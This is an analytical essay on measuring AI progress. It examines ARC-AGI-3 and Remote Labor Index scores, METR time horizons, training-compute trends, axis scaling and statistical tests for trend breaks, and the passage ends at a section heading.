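An analyst who looks at this benchmark after two years will find a slope ratio of 3.6, although the models improved at the same pace throughout. A second benchmark from the same year would not independently confirm an acceleration. Its designers would have set its difficulty just above what the same models could do, so its scores would rise steeply at about the same time.

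Testing older models on a new benchmark supplies some of the missing earlier scores, as when the 2020 contest winner was tested on ARC-AGI-2. But if the older models score at the floor, their results only extend the flat part of the curve. Measuring how fast those models improved requires an easier benchmark that covers the earlier years and a method for linking the two sets of scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

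ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it, while the best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%.

The scoring rule steepens the curve. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and a model needs *a*, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)².

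A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on a level, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels also count for more, so each additional level a model masters raises its score by more than the last. In a game with five levels, a model that matches human efficiency scores 7% for finishing the first level, 20% for two, 40% for three, 67% for four and 100% for all five.

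Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents each turn to the model and keeps a record of earlier ones. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, using features built by the model's developer. The table gives the standard records and the adapter scores for the same models, plus GPT-6.2 Astra, which set a record only with the adapter:

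| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). ARC Prize's results table does not label harnesses, but Fable 5.2 presumably used the adapter to score 97.7%.

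On the standard harness, successive records added 1, 6, 22, 33 and 16 percentage points. In logits, the same gains are 1.1, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.8. The conversion is rough because the score is not a plain success rate, but it removes most of the contrast between the flat curve in spring and the steep rise in summer. Progress was still fast, at 6.6 logits in under eight months, compared with 2 logits a year in the steady example.

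The steepest rise, from 7.8% to 30.2% in 15 days, is between models from two different companies, so it is weak evidence of how fast either company is progressing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test that model at only one of its reasoning settings. The results table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June. A score for it might have split one jump into two smaller ones.

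Changing the harness can raise a score as much as changing the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old turns. That is a gain of 1.4 logits, about the typical gain from one record to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

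Many reports of Astra's release nevertheless compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the gain was 55 points, not 92. A chart drawn from ARC Prize's results table also mixes harnesses. It rises 70 points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 37 of which come from the change of harness.

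ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is appropriate. ARC Prize leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that customers use. For measuring a trend, using the same harness throughout matters more than which harness is chosen. Only the standard harness has scores going back to March, though it may understate the abilities of models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning.

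A chart of the best score from any system, including custom harnesses, would show the leap in May. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists custom harnesses that reached 38.1% and 63.1% on the public games that month, while official scores were still near zero. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). These results are weaker evidence of general ability, since anyone can study the public games in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

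Some conditions differed even on the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, whereas Opus 4.8's cost about $10,000, the limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Each score also comes from a single run, and single runs can be erratic. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder considers this a plausible factor in Opus 5's gain, and reports a much smaller improvement on a little-known private puzzle benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of such training for earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Such training would produce a real gain on the benchmark, but a narrower one than the chart suggests.

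ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capability. It found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once the model has worked out how a game works, so its score on that game goes from very low to very high. The floor, the scoring rule and the release dates explain much of why the curve looks flat and then vertical, but they do not explain away a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on one harness in just over five months.

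### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent passes a project if human graders judge its work at least as good as a professional's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* described as "near the floor".

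The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record next rose to 2.9%, and then to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. An update in July 2026 added GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Fable 5 at 15.8%. Import AI (2026) had reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

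These scores correspond to 6, 7, 10, 15, 20, 38, about 50 and 99 projects passed. The early scores are very uncertain. An agent that passes 6 of 240 projects could have a true success rate between about 1% and 5%, so the first few points do not establish a slope.

The apparent bend depends on the scale. From October 2025 to Fable 5's release in June 2026, the record rose by a little under 2 percentage points a month. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, it rose by about 5 points a month, roughly three times as fast. On a logit scale the bend disappears, because the record rose by about a quarter of a logit a month in both periods. But the September scores make the second period look less regular, since the record gained about 0.35 logits in the three months to GPT-6 Astra and nearly 1 logit in the ten weeks after it.

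The test conditions changed as well. For the July update, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and gave them a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. The Center reports that this improved results, but not by how much. Opus 4.6 had scored 4.2% in a different harness, so an unknown part of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% is due to the new conditions. The three July models are easier to compare with one another, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. The jump to 41.3% measures the model alone only if Anthropic's figures come from the same conditions as the July scores.

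A change of grader could have created a jump by itself. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human graders' average pass rate of 3.3% on four earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. If the Center had switched to the automated judge in July, the chart would have shown a jump to scores two to three times as high as those from human graders.

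### Whether attention smooths the curve

Progress on popular benchmarks may look gradual partly because so many people work on them. Someone makes each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so the best score rises in small steps. On a neglected task, nobody makes these small improvements, and the first serious attempt can show several years of progress at once, as can a model released after a long gap.

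Researchers may also stop tuning a new method once it beats the record. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, first appeared on the chart as a small step that understated the advance. Its first published result lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%, but the method became a standard part of training neural networks.

The history of ARC-AGI-1 partly fits the argument. The winner of a 2020 contest with a $20,000 prize scored about 20%. The record was still only 33% when a contest with more than $1 million in prizes began in 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that it rose to 55.5% that year. The contest drew 1,430 teams, but attention was probably not the only cause of the rise. A new technique also appeared, in which a model continues training on the test puzzles' examples.

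OpenAI's o3 then scored 88% in December 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) objects that o3 used far more computation than earlier entries. It puts o3's score at 53% after adjusting for the difference, which would remove the jump. That figure matches the score *ARC-AGI-2* reports for o3 at medium effort, so the original and adjusted scores may come from different versions of the model as well as different computation budgets.

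One objection to the attention argument is that some advances can't be divided into small steps, however many people are looking for them. Merge sort, for example, uses a fundamentally different method from insertion sort and is far faster on long lists. Defenders reply that turning an idea into high performance takes money and further work, so scores usually improve more gradually than ideas do.

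Attention to a benchmark can itself increase suddenly, when someone offers a prize or a company decides to train for the task. But ARC-AGI-3 was already getting plenty of attention. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* counted over a million games played on it before the record rose by 22 points in 15 days.

A smooth curve on a benchmark that many researchers work on may reflect their incentives, so it is weak evidence that an ability nobody has worked on will arrive gradually. But abilities of great economic value seldom stay neglected for long, so progress on obscure tasks is a poor guide to how those abilities will arrive.

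### How often discoveries enter the record

Records of real discoveries don't have a test's floor or ceiling, but they still depend on when someone looks and which date they record. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected 22 such series and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

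The evidence on security flaws is the strongest, because the counts are large or the increase is enormous:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

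These are rates of disclosure rather than discovery. Microsoft publishes most flaws in monthly batches and dates each one by when it fixes it, not when someone finds it. A month in which its engineers clear a backlog therefore looks like a month of many discoveries, while a real surge in discoveries shows up late. In the first half of 2026, records of flaws that attackers have used rose by 10% from the previous six months, while all disclosed flaws rose by 45%. Attacks can follow disclosure by months or years, so it is too early to tell whether the gap will last.

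METR suggests that security may have sped up more than other fields because of heavy spending on the search for flaws. If so, the curve bent because security got more attention, and AI contributed by making the search worth paying for.

There are too few famous mathematical problems to show a change of pace. When METR did its study, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, though important, adds only one point to the series. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is a little more informative. It had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year, and METR counted three more full or partial solutions by August 2026. At the old rate, three or more in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight.

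The list of problems left by Paul Erdős is much longer, but METR had to date each solution by the year of the paper cited for it. The resulting series speeds up in both 2024 and 2026, and METR has no good explanation for the 2024 speedup.

METR found no acceleration in Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, or in the chess program Stockfish, but only the Stockfish result is good evidence that the pace stayed the same. Gurobi became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. It has had no 2026 release yet, so this series could not have shown an acceleration that began in January 2026. By contrast, an independent tester plays every development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013.

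## Logarithmic axes, time horizons and compute trends

Stockfish's gain of 50 points a year forms a straight line partly because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so 50 points multiply them by about 1.33. If we plotted the odds themselves, the same results over 13 years would form a steepening curve that ends at 42 times its starting value. That curve would seem to show an acceleration, although both charts are correct.

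### One series on two axes

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months for ten years. We plot it on two charts, each 20 centimetres high. One has a linear vertical axis and the other a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

| Year | Value | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.02 cm | 10 cm |
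| 8 | 65,536 | 1.25 cm | 16 cm |
| 9 | 262,144 | 5 cm | 18 cm |
| 9.5 | 524,288 | 10 cm | 19 cm |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On the linear axis, the line lies flat for about eight years and then takes off, covering half its height in the last six months. On the logarithmic axis, it climbs one centimetre every six months from beginning to end. If *d* is the doubling time, then

log₂(value) = log₂(starting value) + time ÷ *d*,

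which is a straight line with a slope of 1/*d*.

On a linear chart, steady exponential growth always seems to take off just before the chart ends, wherever that is. If we stop the series at year 8 and stretch the axis to fit, the takeoff moves to years 6 to 8, which looked flat on the full chart.

Logarithmic axes have the opposite weakness of making sudden jumps look small. On a chart that spans ten powers of ten, a twofold jump takes up 3% of the height, or 6 millimetres on our 20-centimetre chart. Few readers would notice it among scattered points, although it equals six months of progress in this series. Bends in the trend are easier to see because their effect accumulates. If the pace doubled, the series would reach 16 times its old trend after two years, a gap of 2.4 centimetres on the same chart.

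### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. It has grown by so many powers of ten that nearly every chart of it uses a logarithmic axis. Analysts often estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

At about 6 operations per parameter per training token, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) took about 3 × 10²³ operations. When a company doesn't publish its parameter and token counts, analysts estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a logarithmic axis makes both these errors and real jumps harder to see.

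Published estimates of how fast training compute is growing differ widely. Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, studied 123 milestone models and divided the history of training compute into three eras. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, published a further analysis in 2024.

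| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs since 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone models before 2010 | About 20 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone models from 2010 | About 6 months | 4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models from late 2015 | About 10 months | 2.3 times |
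| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable and frontier models, 2010 to 2024 | 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest language models, 2017 to 2024 | About 4 months | Up to 9 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. OpenAI's series ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a Go program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Generating millions of games took an enormous amount of compute for its time. We can see how much this one program matters by measuring growth between pairs of well-known models, with OpenAI's estimates for the first three and Epoch AI's for GPT-4:

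| From | To | Months | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 61 | About 300,000 times | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | About 2 times | About 30 months |
| AlexNet | GPT-3 | 92 | About 600,000 times | 4.8 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 34 | About 70 times | 5.6 months |

A chart of training compute that includes AlphaGo Zero shows explosive growth until 2017 and then a near halt. Without AlphaGo Zero, the line from AlexNet to GPT-4 is almost straight. AlphaGo Zero lies about 40 times above the line from AlexNet to GPT-3, or about two years ahead of it. It is better described as one exceptional project than as evidence that compute growth changed in 2017.

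Language models' compute grew fast for a similar reason. In 2017 they used far less than the largest AI systems of other kinds, so they spent a few years catching up. After they reached the frontier around 2020, their growth slowed to about five times a year. A chart of language models alone therefore has a downward bend that a chart of all frontier models lacks.

The choice of boundary between eras also affects how large the acceleration appears. Sevilla and colleagues start the deep learning era at about 2010, when the doubling time falls from 20 months to 6 and the line on a logarithmic axis becomes 3.3 times as steep. A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's study puts the break at 2012, with the doubling time falling from two years to 3.4 months and the line becoming 7 times as steep. Both analyses find that growth became much faster around the time deep learning took hold, and no plausible choice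 of models removes this bend, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

The third era is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues treated the very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 as a separate group, whose training compute started 10 to 100 times higher than that of other models but grew more slowly. This grouping makes the frontier jump in 2015 and then rise more slowly. But if both trends had continued, the ordinary models would have caught up with the very large ones after four to eight years, so the groups could not have stayed separate for long. A single line through all the models, with a few outliers above it, fits the same history without a third era.

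### From compute to capability

Smooth growth in compute gives some reason to expect smooth progress. Average prediction error follows a power law in compute, so steady growth in compute should cut avoidable error by about the same proportion every year. A steady compute trend also makes it less likely that a sudden gain in test scores came from a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

Compute trends are a limited guide to capability, because compute is only one input. AlphaGo Zero took about half as much compute to train as GPT-3 and could only play Go. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although Epoch AI believes that it took less compute to train. OpenAI had shifted effort from larger training runs towards teaching models to reason.

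Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error was halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, the two together grow between 8 and 24 times a year. Algorithmic progress could speed up or slow down within that range without being detected, while the compute chart stayed straight. Even a steady fall in prediction error can produce sudden success on a task, for instance when an answer needs many correct steps.

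### How METR builds the time horizon

Compute has a natural unit but measures an input, and METR wanted an axis with a natural unit for what models can do. METR researcher David Rein says in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to follow progress over many years. Human working time covers a much wider range. One of METR's easiest tasks, picking which of a few files probably contains a password, takes a person seconds. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled, takes an engineer about eight hours.

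METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic axis. This keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task,

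odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*.

The fit finds *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance the odds must be 4 to 1, so

80% time horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts 70% success on three-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

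The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. A model also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of solving each task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

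METR's first time-horizon analysis, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, kept the method but expanded the suite to 228 tasks, with more long ones. The new suite shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

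### Modelling choices and the newest models

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. The mistake tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Alexander Barry then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter, in a post for METR (2026). The effects were largest for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the end of the task suite:

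| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope *β* for all models | A little over 8 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

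In the second row, better performance seemingly paradoxically lowers the 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes the curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without these failures, the curve is steeper and the 50% horizon is shorter, but the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

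Barry used each curve to predict results on tasks left out of the fit, and the predictions were best when all models had the same slope. Using a shared slope is therefore a serious alternative to the standard method, and it lowers the time horizon by about 30%.

The correction for errors in human times is more speculative. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated. Barry added further random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. He could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

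Results on the private tasks show most clearly how a few tasks can create an apparent jump. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of a little under five hours. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was an increase of 1.3 doublings, about twice what a four-month doubling time would predict. But on private tasks alone, its horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon is about the same with or without the public tasks, as it is for most models, the gain was roughly on trend.

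Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems whose solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model was good at that kind of problem in general. The jump may be real for this kind of work, but it is poor evidence of a jump across software tasks in general.

### Errors that leave the slope alone

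If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too. On a logarithmic axis, this error moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

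An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose METR's contractors on long tasks were more skilled than those on short ones, so recorded times rose only as the 0.9th power of the times an average professional would need. Distances on the logarithmic axis would shrink by a tenth, and a true doubling time of four months would appear as about 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler notes that such a bias could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

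The relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI can also vary with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and allowed its relation to human time to curve. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

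This could create two false bends, because even if ability rose steadily, the true horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then slow down. METR's published chart largely avoids the problem because its method assumes that difficulty always rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, which leaves out the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's estimates, after rescaling, match their own model's ability scores almost perfectly, and more closely than they match the corrected horizons. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability on a logit-like scale, with its axis labelled in hours. That makes it a better guide to the pace of progress than to the exact length of task a model can handle, at least for models with horizons of a few minutes.

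### Running out of long tasks

None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little data on tasks longer than the strongest models' 50% time horizons. If success rates decline with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's, a model with a 24-hour horizon should solve 60% of 12-hour tasks, while one with a 12-hour horizon should solve 50%. With 30 independent tasks, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, so a test of that size can barely distinguish the two models.

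Time-horizon estimates for recent models are highly uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A single estimate in this range can't show whether progress jumped, continued at its usual pace or slowed.

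Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest. METR calculates each interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise all their horizons together. But the newest models' horizons would rise the most, because only those models solve many of the long tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the update, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite contains much longer tasks, so the old 30-hour limit no longer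 applies. But part of any difference between Astra and earlier models could come from the change of suite, as it did between the first version and version 1.1.

Small differences in slope on a logarithmic chart become large differences in hours. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A doubling time of seven months would raise it to 16 hours within a year, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise it to 50 hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. If Astra's working week is 40 hours, the horizon reached that upper figure before the end of the year.

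### Whether any axis has equal intervals

To say that progress has sped up, we need a scale on which equal distances stand for equal amounts of improvement. We can use test scores to rank models, but perhaps not to measure how much better one is than another. If so, any transformation that keeps the models in the same order is as legitimate as the original scale, and changing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve.

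In the steady example, progress is constant when measured in logits but fastest in the middle when measured in percentages. The odds of success on a single step rise by 0.9 in the first year and 6.4 in the second, so on an odds axis the second year looks more than seven times as steep as the first. The models rank in the same order on all three axes.

The ECI also has this problem, because the S-shaped curve it is based on determines the size of its intervals. Time horizons have it in a different form. The time horizon rose by about seven hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the entire gain from the first language models to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that one update improved AI more than all earlier research together. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 1.3 doublings out of many, which seems more reasonable. But that judgement comes from our intuition about the models, since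 the data are the same on either scale.

The exponential growth of the horizon may partly reflect how the time people need rises with difficulty. Suppose that each extra unit of difficulty doubles that time. A model whose ability rises by one unit every few months will then have a horizon that doubles every few months, though its ability is growing linearly. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related argument that, under METR's method, accuracy on HCAST, the set of software problems that makes up most of the suite, predicts a straight line on the logarithmic chart once one assumes a logistic curve. The trend is still real, because the fitting doesn't use release dates and the models had to improve at a steady rate to produce a straight line over time. But exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours, need not mean exponential growth in ability.

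The objection is weaker against sharp bends than against gradual curves. If *g* is a smooth transformation of the scores,

slope on the new axis = *g*′(score) × slope on the old axis.

*g*′ is the steepness of the transformation at that score. Because it varies with the score, the transformation can gradually bend a straight line. But the score is nearly the same just before and just after a breakpoint, so the transformation multiplies both slopes by the same factor and leaves their ratio at that point unchanged. A sudden doubling of the pace therefore appears as a doubling on every smooth axis. With so few models, though, analysts must fit slopes over a year or more on each side, and over that period the choice of axis again affects the ratio.

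The scale itself may also bend the trend. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with longer ones of a different kind, and success may respond differently to ability in the two groups. If so, steady progress would appear to change pace when frontier models moved from one group to the other. This bend would occur at the same score for every company, whenever its models reached it, whereas a new training method that spread quickly would bend every company's trend at about the same date.

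### Units with a meaning of their own

The best reply is that some units have meaning without a theory of intelligence. Two ten-hour jobs take as much paid time as one twenty-hour job, and twice as many operations on the same chips take about twice as long. The change in compute growth around 2010 was therefore a real change in what developers did, whatever one thinks about capability. Rein similarly says that METR measured tasks in human time so that the result would translate directly into the real world.

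The date on which models first complete week-long tasks half the time is the same on any axis, so an employer who cares only about that level can ignore the curvature. Predicting the date is harder, because extending a straight line gives different answers on different axes. If the horizon has just gone from 10 hours to 20 in four months, a straight line reaches 40 hours in another eight months on a linear axis, but in another four on a logarithmic axis. The choice between them has to rest on past data, and METR's original study found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line.

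Although time horizons use a meaningful unit, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and its human times come from people new to the project. Human time can also miss differences in difficulty. Filan points out that solving a simple differential equation may take people who know how no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR tries to leave out expertise, because models already have plenty of it, and to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

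Revenue is also an indirect measure of AI capability. A dollar of revenue is the same size in any year, and sales show what customers will pay for AI. But sales can double without any change in the models if a company raises its prices or signs a few large contracts.

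## How to test whether a trend has changed

After choosing the scores, dates and axis, an analyst has to decide whether one line describes the points or the trend changed at some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit is evidence of a change only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

### A line with a jump and a bend

The two-segment model allows both kinds of change at once. If *T* is the breakpoint, then

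up to *T*: score = *a* + *b* × *t*

after *T*: score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *J* + *B* × (*t* − *T*),

with random scatter around both lines. Here *a* is the starting level, *b* the old slope, *J* the jump and *B* the bend, and the slope ratio is (*b* + *B*) ÷ *b*. In the steady example, *b* is one sixth of a logit a month. The training method that adds one logit at once gives *J* = 1 and *B* = 0, while the one that doubles the pace gives *J* = 0 and *B* = 1/6.

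Many analysts leave out *J*, which forces the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. This makes sense for a quantity that can't jump, such as the Earth's average temperature, but AI scores can, and leaving out *J* then makes a jump look like a change in slope. Suppose the extra logit arrives just after month 12, and an analyst fits two connected lines to error-free monthly measurements up to month 18. With the breakpoint set at month 12, the slope ratio is about 1.75, although the pace never changed. If the breakpoint is estimated from the data instead, it lands on month 10, before the jump, and the ratio is about 1.9. More data shrink the error, and with the breakpoint at month 12 and measurements up to month 24, the ratio falls to 1.1.

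### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all *n* points and adds up the squared errors, *S*₁, then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up theirs, *S*₂. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [*S*₂ ÷ (*n* − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra quantities in the two-line model (the jump and the bend), and the 4 is the total number of quantities it estimates. If 16 models give *S*₁ = 40 and *S*₂ = 25, then *F* is 7.5 ÷ 2.08 = 3.6. With 16 points, *F* exceeds 3.9 by chance alone one time in twenty, so this result just misses the usual 5% standard, even though adding the second line reduced the squared error by more than a third.

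A test for a break at a chosen date is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. An analyst who had predicted that OpenAI's first reasoning model would change the pace could test its release date, September 2024. But picking a date because the chart bends there amounts to searching the scores for the best date by eye.

### Searching for the best date

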